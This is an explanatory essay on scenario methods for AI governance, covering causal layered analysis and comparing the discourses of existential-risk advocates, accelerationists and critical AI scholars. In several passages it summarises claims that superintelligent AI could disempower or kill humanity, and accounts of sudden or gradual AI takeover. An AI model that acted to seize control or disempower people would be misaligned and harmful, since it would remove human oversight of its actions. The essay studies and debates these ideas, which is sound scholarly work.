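# Building scenarios for advanced AI from competing discourses, and using them to test governance plans

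## What does it mean to build a scenario from a discourse?

Discourse-based scenario construction is a way of planning for the future when people disagree about the present. An analyst collects rival accounts of a subject and works out the future each one implies, which gives planners a set of possible futures to test a plan against. For advanced AI, these are mostly governance plans, such as licensing rules, treaties and liability laws. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. A system that could do nearly all the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a patent lawyer, at least as well as they do, would qualify. A program that only reads X-rays is too narrow to qualify, however well it reads them.

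The method combines two older lines of work, scenario writing and the study of discourses and shared visions. Scenario writing began in the US military administration in the 1950s, notably around Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and later spread to business through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, according to Goeminne and Mutombo's *The Field of Scenarios*. The study of discourses and shared visions comes from the social sciences, where scholars of science and technology examine how a society's idea of a good future influences what it builds. Computing researchers took up scenarios late. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) found 59 full papers that used scenarios in a decade of the field's main digital library. Of these, 21 dealt chiefly with AI, all but one of them from 2022 or later.

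### The basic terms

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Its author thinks it could happen but doesn't claim that it is the likely one. For example, a scenario might be a short history of the years 2028 to 2036 in which government departments hand more and more casework to AI systems, until no minister can find staff who know how to do it without them. In 1967, Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener used "scenario" only for a sequence of events and called a portrait of the end state an "image of the future", but practitioners now use "scenario" for both.

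A forecast is a claim about what will most likely happen, such as "There is a 70% chance that AI systems will handle most insurance claims by 2032." In 2032, anyone can look at the insurance industry and score the forecast. Nobody can score a scenario this way, which is a large part of why people complain that scenario work lacks rigour.

The political theorist John Dryzek calls a discourse "a shared way of apprehending the world", a phrase that appears in The Open University's *Evolving discourses concerning environmental decision making and sustainable development*. Discourses are useful for building scenarios because people who share one have already settled, often without noticing, what counts as a problem, a cause, an expert and a solution. For example, people who talk about AI as a race between countries see falling behind as the problem, hesitation as the cause, engineers and security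 officials as the experts, and more computing power, sooner, as the solution. Somebody who talks about AI as a question of wages and working conditions would identify a different problem, cause, expert and solution when looking at the same data centre.

A sociotechnical imaginary is a collectively held vision of a desirable or feared future tied to a technology, strong enough to shape institutions and policy. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term in 2009 with nations in mind. In 2015 Jasanoff extended it to companies, social movements and professional societies, according to *Shaping the future*, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne's review of 306 papers on the idea. Her main definition covers only desirable futures, but CASTAC (2024), a group of anthropologists of technology, cites a version that adds resistance against undesirable ones. The definition needs that addition to cover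 AI, because many shared visions of AI are of futures people dread.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) reads two essays from late 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as versions of a single imaginary. Both essays present artificial general intelligence (AGI) as historically inevitable and transformative for civilisation, and the firms developing it as indispensable to its going well. An imaginary differs from a discourse mainly in its connection to power. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, associates imaginaries with the active exercise of state power and the management of dissent, whereas a discourse may be only a way of speaking.

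Deep uncertainty exists when people cannot agree on the model of how things work or on the probabilities. A fire insurer faces ordinary uncertainty, because it knows roughly how many houses will burn but not which ones. By contrast, people who disagree about whether AI systems that help to design their successors would set off a sharp acceleration or soon run short of chips and experiments disagree about which mechanism matters, so they have no common model from which to work out the odds. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this, which it calls ambiguity, where planners may have several models and no way to tell which is more plausible.

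To stress-test a plan is to check it against several scenarios and find the conditions under which it fails, so that somebody can strengthen it beforehand. Banks and infrastructure operators are familiar subjects of such tests. Townend and colleagues contrast stress testing with risk assessment, in which an analyst weighs both the consequences of a hazard and its likelihood. For example, a law might require a licence for any AI training run above a certain amount of computing power. The law works in a scenario where only giant runs produce dangerous models. In a scenario where small teams can reach the same capability with much less computing power, it covers few of the developers who could build such models. The tester learns that the law depends on dangerous models requiring giant training runs, without having to estimate how likely that is to change.

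### What the user of a scenario wants to know

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) provides the standard way to sort scenarios, which is by the question the user wants to answer. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", exploratory scenarios answer "What can happen?", and normative scenarios answer how to reach a chosen target. Each category has two types. The AI examples below are illustrations.

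| Category | Type | Question | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? | The share of office tasks that AI systems perform in 2030 |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if a specified event occurs? | The same share if a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips |
| Exploratory | External | What can happen to factors outside the user's control? | Paths the AI industry could take, as seen by a small country that hosts none of it |
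| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? | Paths open to that country if it bans AI agents from its public services |
| Normative | Preserving | How can we reach a target by adjusting what exists? | Halving AI accidents through existing product-safety law |
| Normative | Transforming | How can we reach a target when the present structure blocks it? | A world inspectorate for AI, and the steps back from it to today |

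Kahn and Wiener would not have called a forecast a scenario. Börjeson and colleagues count forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners do. For AI, the older usage, which excludes forecasts, seems safer because readers easily mistake a vivid story for a prediction.

External scenarios suit policy testing because they leave out the user's own policies, so several policies can be tested in the same worlds. Scenarios built from discourses fit this category less neatly. As Barkett stresses, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live, which makes it normative, but the analyst uses it to explore what could happen, whether or not anyone likes it. A discourse also usually includes a favoured solution, so a scenario drawn from it tends to have a policy built in. Unless the analyst removes that policy, the test will judge a plan in a world where the plan has already been adopted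 or defeated.

### Four routes to a set of scenarios

The simplest method takes two uncertain variables, each with two extremes, and combines them into a grid of four worlds. Goeminne and Mutombo describe a five-step procedure for this from Peter Schwartz and Jay Ogilvy. A group names the decision it faces, lists the forces that affect it, separates what looks inevitable from what could go either way, ranks the forces by importance and uncertainty to keep two or three, and writes up the results as stories. For AI, the group might choose fast or slow technical progress, and control of the strongest systems by a few organisations or by many. One of the four worlds would then combine fast progress with control by a few. The grid is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the ranking. If public acceptance of AI ranks third and is dropped, it may well look the same in all four worlds, because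 the procedure doesn't require the writers to vary it.

Morphological analysis handles many variables at once. The analyst lists the variables and the possible states of each, then forms every combination that takes one state from each list. Five variables with three states apiece give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Many of them make no sense, so the analyst checks the states in pairs and removes pairs that cannot coexist, such as a worldwide halt to the training of large models and a dozen companies openly racing to train them. Five variables form ten pairs, each with nine pairings of states, so the analyst makes 90 judgements, and a single forbidden pairing rules out 27 of the 243 combinations. According to FoAM's *scenario methods*, a summary by a network of artists and researchers, Börjeson and colleagues class the technique among those for checking consistency. It does this well, but it doesn't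 determine which few of the surviving combinations deserve a story.

Extrapolation and modelling start from measured trends. The simplest method is to fit a growth rate, carry it forward, and then vary it. To use invented figures, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete would grow 64-fold in two years if it doubled every four months, but eightfold if it doubled every eight. More complex models include how trends affect one another, as World3 did for population, production and resource use in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). World3's reputation suffered because readers took it for a prediction, but Goeminne and Mutombo argue that it showed where the world was heading if nothing profound changed. The same caution would apply to any curve for AI, since laws, wars and public refusal can all change the rate.

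Analysts can also build scenarios from discourses by taking each rival account of the present and following it to the future it implies. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) come close to doing this, although they analyse visions and do not build scenarios. They took one text each from people who fear that AI will end humanity, people who want to speed up its development, and critics of its present harms. For each text, they asked what future society looks like, who wins and loses, how technology fits into history, and how much room people have to act. The answers provide much of the content of a scenario. The accelerationist text, for instance, implies a future of compounding growth and abundance, provided that regulators do not interfere. To develop such a text into a full scenario, analysts often use causal layered analysis, Sohail Inayatullah's method for working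 down from the headlines about an issue to its causes, the worldview behind them and the underlying myth.

Barnett and colleagues quote the futures scholar Cynthia Selin, who wrote in 2006 that scenarios are "always selective and political". One advantage of building scenarios from discourses is that the selection is more open, because the analyst has to say whose account each future comes from. A group that builds a two-by-two grid makes its selection in the ranking step, which later readers may never see.

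The route is also ambiguous, because a discourse can lead to a future either because its account of the present is correct or because the people who hold it get their way. If those who fear human extinction are right and the world ignores them, the scenario is a catastrophe. If they get their way, the scenario is an international halt to AI development, and perhaps nobody ever learns whether they were right. The same discourse can therefore produce opposite scenarios, and an analyst who does not say which reading is in use can switch between them partway through a story.

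### Why disagreement should count as uncertainty

An analyst who builds scenarios from discourses assumes that disagreement about values and causes is a source of uncertainty about what will happen, because people act on what they believe. Drawing a grid or fitting a curve doesn't require an analyst to ask what people believe.

The assumption is easy to accept for claims about causes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, records one speaker's argument that AI progress compounds steadily, with no sudden leap to infinity, and that open-source software and competition therefore keep rival systems roughly level. If this argument is wrong, one system might pull far ahead of the rest. Until evidence shows which side is mistaken, both futures remain possible.

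Disagreement about values is harder. If one person prizes equality and another prizes growth, that alone doesn't make any event more or less likely. Their values affect events only if they act on them and have the means to change something. Barkett draws here on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about technology affect the present. A confident promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make its fulfilment more likely. Oldenburg and Papyshev report a similar finding from Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. Governments that had committed money and made promises came under pressure to deliver, and became locked into their visions.

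This supports a modest version of the assumption, that shared visions are among the causes of what happens, but it does not show that each discourse corresponds to one particular future. Hendriks and colleagues describe a study of carbon-removal technologies in Sweden, where technical experts and some policymakers backed a vision that never caught on in the wider society. They also describe how three countries adopted the same innovation model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in different forms. Britain made it a local cluster around Cambridge, Portugal a nationwide network, and Singapore part of a strategy of global alliances. The discourse of existential risk also contains more than one future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes its older accounts of a sudden AI takeover from newer ones in which humanity loses control gradually.

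Different speakers can also describe the same future. Altman and Amodei lead competing companies with different attitudes to risk, but Barkett finds the same imaginary in both their essays, so counting speakers would overstate the number of futures. Two essays are a small base, and Barkett concedes that a close reading cannot show whether they persuaded any audience. Barkett also points out that the poor and the sick of the developing world, whom both essays present as the great beneficiaries of AI, had no part in writing the vision. If discourses matter because people act on them, the accounts of the powerful deserve the most attention. But scenarios built only from those accounts will leave out whatever the powerful have failed to imagine, which a stress test is supposed to find.

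### The claims that need examining

Anyone who recommends this method for AI governance is committed to three claims. The first is that the futures it produces differ in what happens, not only in how people judge it. But Goeminne and Mutombo, citing van Notten et al. (2003), say that many exercises that promise alternative scenarios produce futures that are at best marginally unconventional. Using rival discourses adds to this risk, because two camps can describe the same events, one as a triumph and the other as a theft, and a careless analyst will count these as two scenarios.

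For a government, the most important claim about these scenarios is that they expose weaknesses in its plans. A fair test compares them with what a competent critic would find by reading the plan and thinking hard for an afternoon. If the critic would find the same faults, the scenarios have added little except extra work.

These scenarios also lack numbers, which supporters say one can tolerate or fix. The argument for tolerating this is that a stress test can show that a licensing law fails when training becomes cheap without giving the probability that it will. But when one plan fails in one scenario and its rival fails in another, the choice between them depends on how likely each scenario is and how bad each failure would be. The argument for fixing it draws on climate research, where, as Townend and colleagues describe, scenarios set out how conditions may change and researchers then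 use models to estimate the range of responses. Climate researchers can do this because their models of the atmosphere and oceans have been tested. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a society with advanced AI.

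## How does causal layered analysis turn an argument into a scenario?

In causal layered analysis (CLA), an analyst works down through four layers of an argument, from headlines to myth. The analyst then chooses a worldview or image for a future society and works back up, asking what institutions that society would have and what would appear in its news.

Inayatullah (2004), in *The Causal Layered Analysis (CLA) Reader*, traces the method to a 1993 workshop in Bangkok, where participants discussed the city's traffic. They began with jams and pollution, for which the obvious remedy was to hire transport consultants. Looking for causes, they found too few roads and proposed building more. They then blamed Thailand's model of industrial growth, which concentrated wealth in the capital, and argued that the country should decentralise its economy. The workshop illustrates the method's assumption,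 set out in *Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 1998), that the way people frame a problem changes both the solution and who is responsible for carrying it out.

### What Inayatullah took from poststructuralism

As a student at the University of Hawai'i in the late 1970s, Inayatullah found his department split. Some members wanted better data, others wanted to build shared meanings, and the poststructuralists questioned the categories everyone else was using. Poststructuralism is a movement in philosophy and the social sciences whose adherents think language helps to make the world it seems only to describe. For example, when forecasters predict population size, Inayatullah asks why they count population and not communities, and why they worry more about growth rates than about levels of consumption. He drew mainly on the French philosopher Michel Foucault.

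He assembled five poststructuralist tools. The loss of entry-level jobs to AI can illustrate them. Deconstruction means taking a text apart to ask whom it favours and whom it leaves out. A report on falling graduate vacancies, for example, leaves out everyone who never went to university. Genealogy traces how one way of talking came to dominate, so an analyst might ask when employers began to describe junior staff as a cost. Distance means using an imagined world to make the present look strange. If beginners in that world paid firms for the chance to work, today's custom of paying people while they learn would look surprisingly generous.

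The fourth tool, alternative pasts and futures, treats the accepted history as one version among several, often the winners' version. For example, displaced weavers would tell a different history of machinery. Reordering knowledge means asking how another culture or period would divide up the subject. Members of a medieval guild were apprentices, journeymen or masters, and would have found the category "entry-level job" puzzling.

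These tools set rival discourses side by side, but Inayatullah also wanted a way to show that some accounts go deeper than others. He found one in the teaching of the Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar, who described the mind as a set of shells. The futures scholar Richard Slaughter had sorted futures research into popular, problem-solving and epistemological kinds, and Inayatullah saw that such a typology could become a method. Although the method has "causal" in its name, neither source was a theory of what causes social change.

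### The four layers

Suppose firms hire fewer junior office staff because AI systems now do much of what beginners used to do. The illustrative claims below come from one discourse, that of people who see a first job mainly as training.

The litany is the problem as the public hears it. The analyst asks what people say is wrong and collects figures, trends and events, mostly from the news media. One headline might read "Graduate vacancies fall for third year as AI takes junior work". Inayatullah warns that such claims are often exaggerated and seldom connected to one another, so readers feel helpless or conclude that somebody else should act. The proposed solution is usually quick, direct action by the government or a large company, such as a subsidy for every graduate hired.

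At the system layer, the analyst looks for the social, economic, technical and political causes of the problem. The evidence is interpreted data, and it usually comes from policy institutes, academics and opinion writers. They might explain that a junior auditor's routine work used to cover the cost of her training, but AI now does that work, and a rival firm can hire her as soon as she becomes useful. Solutions at this layer tend to be partnerships, such as a training fund that government and employers both pay into. Inayatullah observes that people working at this layer may question the data but still accept the way the problem is framed.

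The worldview layer contains whatever people must believe for those causes to seem natural. Their language, ideologies and history of ideas provide the evidence. Inayatullah suggests examining stakeholders' interests, ideologies, civilisations or what he calls epistemes, the limits on what people in a given period can know, depending on the situation. For a 2001 project with the Australian drug industry, whose brief excluded alternative medicine, he used stakeholder interests alone. In the jobs example, the underlying belief might be that work forms a person and that each generation owes the next a way into it. According to Inayatullah, this kind of analysis tends to appear in fringe journals, and the people who act on it are citizens and voluntary associations. Their solution is to change how people think, in this case about what a firm is for.

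At the fourth layer, the analyst looks for the story or image that gives the issue its emotional force. The evidence is folk sayings, slogans, archetypes and old stories, and the speakers are typically artists and mystics. A myth in this sense need not be false. People who see first jobs as training might say that firms are eating their seed corn, like a hungry farmer who eats the grain he should have kept for sowing. Inayatullah gives leaders and artists the task of finding a solution at this layer, by bringing the story to light and imagining a different one.

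Acting at the deeper layers is slower and harder. A government can subsidise graduate posts within months, but a new idea of what firms owe the young may take decades to spread. Inayatullah therefore wants a policy to include steps at every layer.

### Moving down and moving across

An analyst can move down the layers of one discourse to find the assumptions that support its claims, or move across a single layer to compare rival discourses. The table shows both moves for the jobs example, adding a second discourse in which a job is mainly a way to produce something.

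| Layer | A first job is training | A first job is output |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | "AI shuts graduates out of office careers" | "Graduates lack the skills that employers need" |
| System | Firms that train beginners lose them to rivals, and AI has taken the work that paid for training | Universities teach tasks that AI does better, and courses change slowly |
| Worldview | Each generation owes the next a way in | People should move to wherever they add most value |
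| Myth or metaphor | Eating the seed corn | The tractor that freed the farmhand |

Reading down the first column shows why a subsidy would disappoint the people who hold this view. A subsidy is a remedy for a temporary shortage of posts, but they think firms have abandoned a duty. Reading across the third row shows that the two camps could accept the same employment figures and still disagree. According to Inayatullah, separate scenarios come mainly from this comparison between worldviews. His example is the future of population, which looks very different to people who take "go forth and multiply" as a command than it does to women's groups rethinking childbirth and child-raising.

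He also allows scenarios at each depth, which can cause confusion. For a shortage of city parking, one scenario adds garages, another has people work from home, a third distributes spaces by lottery, and a fourth does away with cars. These scenarios differ in how much the analyst is willing to question, and they needn't come from rival camps. Anyone building a set of futures from competing discourses should compare those discourses at the same layer, or the set will mix small adjustments with social revolutions.

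### The procedure

Inayatullah offers advice and case studies more than a fixed recipe, but together they support the following sequence.

1. State the issue in words that the rival camps would accept. "Firms are hiring fewer beginners" will do, whereas "AI is robbing the young" already belongs to one camp. In workshops, Inayatullah prefers to begin CLA after participants have gathered a lot of material, because the layers help them to sort it.
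2. Fill the four layers for one discourse. As a rough guide, claims that anyone can easily check belong in the litany, and proposals that name actors and their relationships belong in the system layer. Sweeping claims that are hard to verify usually express a worldview, while sayings, slogans and old stories go in the fourth layer.
3. Repeat for each rival discourse. At a city council workshop on ageing, the facilitator did this without any theory. Participants wrote headlines and explained what had prompted them. They then split into four groups, one for each generation, reread the headlines from that generation's point of view and said how they felt.
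4. Choose the worldview or metaphor that will prevail in the future under study. It can come from one of the discourses, which gives a future where that camp gets its way, or it can be new. Participants in a seminar on falling enrolments at an Australian university contrasted the university as a prison with the university as a garden of knowledge, then used the garden to imagine futures they wanted.
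5. Work up to the system. Decide which laws, markets, organisations and technologies would exist if people lived by that worldview or metaphor.
6. Write the litany of that future, including its headlines, statistics and complaints. Then check that the scenario has visible features, a working system, a dominant worldview and an underlying story. Inayatullah recommends the same check for scenarios that come from other methods.

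Suppose that at step 4 the analyst chooses the teaching hospital as a new metaphor for the office. Junior doctors treat patients under supervision, even when senior doctors would be quicker, because otherwise there would eventually be no senior doctors. At the system layer, accountancy firms might have to give trainees a share of the audits that AI could do alone, with public money covering the cost of the delay. In the new litany, clients would complain about slow audits, a trainee's mistake would cost a pension fund millions, and the finance ministry would try to cut the number of training places.

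### Where judgement enters most

The step from metaphor to institutions and events depends most on the analyst's judgment. A colleague can check a claim attributed to a discourse by looking up who made it, but no such record exists for the institutions of an imagined society. A metaphor suggests a few relationships, here between a senior, a junior and a client, but it doesn't settle who pays, who enforces the rules or what happens when somebody breaks them. Analysts fill these gaps from their own knowledge and beliefs about how societies change.

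A second analyst might take the same teaching hospital and think first of medical licences. In the resulting scenario, nobody may sign an audit without five years of supervised practice, and the state pays nothing. Firms train few people, so licensed auditors become scarce and small companies struggle to find one. The first scenario strains the public budget while the second creates a shortage of auditors, so the same employment policy could succeed in one and fail in the other.

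Even one analyst can draw different answers from the same outlook. Writing about the future of the United Nations, Inayatullah asks how a premodern outlook would approach global governance. His example is consensus in the 1998 paper and empire in the 2004 version of the same passage. Both are defensible, since premodern societies had village councils as well as emperors. But a treaty would fare very differently under consensus than under an empire.

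According to an appendix to the 1998 paper, solutions at the fourth layer can "rarely be rationally designed". Analysts can still write down their reason for each step from metaphor to institution, so that readers who reject one step can see which parts of the scenario depend on it. Inayatullah often omits these reasons from his own case studies. For a 1995 session on budgets with senior managers at the same Australian university, he lists four scenarios, from the collapse of the country's university system to a return to Enlightenment values, but doesn't show how each one followed from the layers. He also calls the session the least satisfying of his many analyses. The managers could hardly step outside the administrative and capitalist discourse, because their jobs depended on it.

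### Are the layers causes?

If one thing causes another, changing the first should change the second, and in principle somebody can check whether it does. Researchers could check claims at the system layer, for example by comparing countries that have a training levy with countries that don't. Claims about worldviews are harder to check, because the analyst often infers the worldview from the same statements and policies that it is supposed to explain.

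*Duck, You Sucker! Causal Layered Analysis and Philosophy of Science*, an essay on a University of Turku blog, raises the related question of whether explanations at the system layer are evidence for an account of the worldview, or can only be given once the worldview is in place. If they depend on the worldview, the analyst cannot use system-level findings to test it independently, because it has already determined which findings count.

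Riedy, in *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis* (2008), argues that the layers mix different kinds of thing. He draws on Ken Wilber's Integral Theory, which separates inner experience from outward behaviour, and individuals from groups. In these terms, the litany and system layers both describe outward facts, with different degrees of sophistication, while the two layers below them describe shared culture. An analyst who moves from system to worldview has therefore switched from outward facts to culture, and has not necessarily found a deeper cause. Riedy adds that CLA favours cultural explanations and neglects individuals, which matters when one powerful politician can block a policy. It would also matter for entry-level jobs if a few chief executives decided how many beginners the largest firms hired.

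Inayatullah's main reply is that a discourse not only causes an issue but also helps to make it the issue that it is. This is persuasive up to a point. If nobody thought of a first job as training, firms might still hire fewer beginners, but nobody would regard this as a loss of training. However, Inayatullah also makes ordinary causal claims. From an analysis he presented in a 2003 lecture to Brisbane City Council, he concludes that national leaders' use of fear shapes migration policy, and that social and economic factors do not. He doesn't compare countries or periods in a way that could separate the effects of fear from those of the other factors. Elsewhere he argues that family-planning campaigns often fail without an image of a secure future, and cites the low birth rates of the Indian state of Kerala. But by his own account, Kerala also had social security, which belongs in the system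 layer.

Inayatullah also answers Riedy directly in *Theory and practice in transformation*, objecting that Riedy and Slaughter judge CLA in Integral Theory's terms and present their own approach as the higher one. The objection counts against Riedy's proposal to rank worldviews and scenarios by how developed and inclusive they are. But a reader can reject that ranking and still agree that the third layer changes the subject.

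It is safest to treat the layers as a way of organising a scenario, and each link from a myth up to an event as the analyst's hypothesis. This fits the purpose Inayatullah has claimed for the method since 1998, and restated in 2014 (Inayatullah, 2014), of opening up alternative futures rather than predicting. A stress test can use such a scenario as long as each link is plausible.

### What belongs in the fourth layer?

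Inayatullah gives no firm rule for telling a myth from a metaphor, or either of them from a worldview. When describing the Bangkok workshop in his 1998 paper, he puts the "Big City Outlook", the belief that city life is superior to rural life, in the worldview layer. In the 2004 chapter, he moves it to the myth layer in the text but leaves it under worldview in the table. He says that arguing about where ideas belong defeats the purpose of the layers. That is reasonable in a workshop meant to loosen people's thinking, but less so when the whole scenario is supposed to be built from the myth layer.

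In practice, people who use causal layered analysis focus on metaphor and neglect myth. *Myth in CLA* cites a survey by Wahab (2024) of 292 papers on the method, in which "metaphor" was among the five most frequent keywords and "myth" appeared no more than five times.

Cowart (2022), in *Living Between Myth and Metaphor*, divides the fourth layer into three because his students saw its value but thought its distinctions "muddy". An organising metaphor is an image that holds a group's ideas together. A myth is an archetype, such as the outlaw, which changes very slowly or not at all. Between them he puts the situating metaphor, which shows where in a familiar plot the speakers believe they are. For the plot he uses the hero's journey, Joseph Campbell's pattern in which a hero leaves the ordinary world, undergoes trials and returns home changed. He also gives each of the other layers a fixed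 source, such as real headlines for the litany and a ready-made model of values for the worldview, which makes it easier to compare two analysts' results.

Cowart tried this on eight stories about the global financial crisis that Inayatullah had analysed. In the banking story, the loss of trust is the hero's call to adventure, and restored faith in the system is the return home. He suggests that such a wide gap between the two stages may make it hard to persuade people to act. The same idea applies to the jobs illustration, where people who talk about seed corn place themselves before the disaster, with time to prevent it, whereas people who talk about the tractor look back from a happy ending. The two camps therefore disagree about timing, which the earlier table did not show, as well as values, and a scenario writer needs to know which of them expects a crisis.

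The repair narrows the analyst's choices but doesn't remove them. Cowart acknowledges that the analysis is subjective and that scholars have criticised the hero's journey as a pattern forced onto very different stories. In one example, he takes a line from Amanda Gorman's poem for the 2021 US presidential inauguration, "We've braved the belly of the beast", and places the speaker just before the middle of the plot. Because "we've braved" describes something already done, another reader could reasonably place her later, after the worst is over.

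### Does the method favour transformation?

Inayatullah wants CLA to create "transformative spaces" and to disturb present power relations. An analyst who shares these aims will be tempted to choose a new metaphor every time, and so produce only futures in which everything changes. The futures scholar Peter Bishop raised a related objection, that CLA treats deep values as better than the litany. Inayatullah admits that the method values depth more highly, but he replies that every system creates its own litany, so even the ecological partnership society that some activists hope for would in time become an official truth that nobody questions. He also warns that people who dwell on myths and neglect systems risk disaster.

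His case studies are more balanced than his stated aims. He prepared six analyses for a 2003 report on ageing in Queensland, and one of them describes a future in which the number of old people grows and nothing much goes wrong. The worldview in that analysis is short-termism, and the myth is the Australian phrase "she'll be right". A workshop on housing for people with disabilities also produced a future in which segregation continues, with an occasional feel-good media campaign.

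The procedure can therefore produce a scenario in which things carry on much as they are, if the analyst keeps the dominant metaphor at step 4. For entry-level jobs, the myth might be that every generation complains about the job market. Firms would shed junior posts a few at a time, some new posts would appear elsewhere, and governments would commission reports. A plan for emergency job guarantees could fail in this future because no single year would look bad enough to trigger it.

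## Which discourses about advanced AI compete, and how are they identified?

After filling in the four layers for one discourse, an analyst must do the same for its rivals, and so needs a list of them. Scholars who study discourse about advanced AI usually name three groups: people who fear extinction, accelerationists, and critics of present harms. The list should also include competition between countries, because it shapes the AI policies of several large states. Scholars rarely include workers, religious traditions or the governments of poorer countries.

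### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev sorted the groups by how they assess risk and took one text from each. For people who warn of existential risk, they used *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which they call the largest and most established organisation in that camp. For accelerationists, who have few formal organisations, they used *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. For critical AI scholars, they used the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The table gives their findings on four dimensions.

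| Dimension | Existential risk (MIRI) | Accelerationism (Andreessen) | Critical scholarship (DAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills humanity unless governments halt or strictly control its development | Intelligence, energy and abundance feed one another until material scarcity ends | Marginalised communities help to design technology and can refuse it |
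| Social order and values | Safety and survival come first; whoever controls such AI gains power briefly, and then everyone loses | Ambition, efficiency and risk-taking matter most; builders drive progress and regulators obstruct it | Solidarity, reciprocity and fair pay matter most; people now excluded share power |
| Role of science and technology | AI takes over discovery, and people can no longer follow or control it | Technology can solve any material problem, including those it created | Research is political, and its worth depends on who uses it and for whom |
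| Room for human action | A narrow chance for governments to act together | Entrepreneurs can act if governments leave them alone | Communities can organise and take back power over research |

Oldenburg and Papyshev mainly argue that all three texts present AI's path as largely fixed. MIRI expects catastrophe unless there is a global "off switch", Andreessen expects free markets to bring prosperity unless governments interfere, and DAIR expects technology to deepen existing inequalities unless a grassroots movement changes the outcome.

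Oldenburg and Papyshev call this "determinism", which seems too strong. A doctor who tells a patient that she will die without surgery is making a conditional prediction, not a fatalistic one. But on Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, the texts do all leave out outcomes between the extremes. For example, MIRI offers a choice between a worldwide halt and extinction, with no place for a liability law that makes AI companies somewhat more careful. An analyst who knows this can look for the partial successes and partial failures that each camp ignores.

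The claim fits DAIR least well, since DAIR explicitly treats technology as something people can reshape or reject. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that some critical scholars regard reform as futile, but also that this camp supports regulation and has informed the European Union's AI Act, which would be surprising if its members thought laws were useless.

One text per group can show that somebody prominent holds a position and that its parts fit together. It also gives the analyst exact wording that other people can check. But it cannot show how many people in the group agree, or where they disagree with one another. Some of the contrast between groups may also come from the types of document chosen, since DAIR wrote about how to do research, whereas Andreessen wrote a call to arms. The texts are also up to three years apart, and public interest in AI grew enormously during that period. Oldenburg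 and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot.

### What larger collections of texts add

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read far more, but about only one of the discourses. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates and discarded 107 more after reading abstracts or full texts, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three authors read each paper, using a coding sheet based on three questions: how the paper defined AI and connected it to existential risk, how it handled time and probability, and what economic, material and political conditions it assumed.

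Many of the papers treat people and machines as competitors. A considerable share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without showing how a machine would acquire them. Papers also commonly put numbers on the danger, and these differ so widely that a single manifesto can hide large disagreements. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, whereas Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini speculate that systems built on language models could reduce the likelihood of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which AI development depends. Among the exceptions, Thorstad argues that growth in computing hardware and in research productivity is slowing, and Leggett compares uncontrollable AI with a corporate market that already manipulates people for profit. A critical scholar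 could as easily have made Leggett's comparison, so the camps are not sharply separated.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They show that many papers are badly argued, but a badly argued claim can still be true, and they accept that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. Their search terms may also explain part of what they found. A social scientist who studies who owns AI infrastructure is unlikely to call it an existential risk, so their search would miss her work. They acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere and that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and MIRI's text would not have qualified for their collection.

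For *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) read 31 English-language texts from the popular debate, mostly published in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Enthusiasts wrote 13 of them, "catastrophists" wrote 10 and critics wrote five, while the other three present several views. The researchers looked for recurring ideas about human nature, agency, the economy and time.

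Enthusiasts and catastrophists both tend to write about "humanity" as a single group that AI affects equally, and both describe the coming change as sudden and unprecedented. Critics also demand urgent action, but they see AI as continuing older forms of discrimination and exploitation. The first two groups differ more clearly on the economy. Enthusiasts want competition with little regulation, while catastrophists want rules to prevent extinction and give less attention to jobs. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also argue that both groups exaggerate what AI can do, but much of their evidence comes from tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it doesn't establish what later systems can do.

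These are nearly the same three camps that Oldenburg and Papyshev describe, but this is weak confirmation because both teams chose the camps before analysing the texts. A different question would produce different groups. If an analyst asks who should make decisions, Andreessen and DAIR are surprisingly close because both distrust central authority, although he would leave decisions to markets and DAIR to communities. Sorting by profession might separate engineers who want technical experts in charge from philosophers who would consult the public, even if they all feared extinction.

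Scholars also disagree about where to place Andreessen. Oldenburg and Papyshev treat him as an opponent of the people who warn of extinction. Bareis and colleagues say that his ties with the investor Peter Thiel and US Vice President JD Vance have helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. Grouping the two camps together makes some sense in a study of belief in a coming transformation, but it is a mistake when testing governance plans, because MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI and Andreessen wants them not to interfere.

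### The arguments at their strongest

The analyst needs the best version of each argument, because a scenario built from a caricature tests a plan against a future nobody expects.

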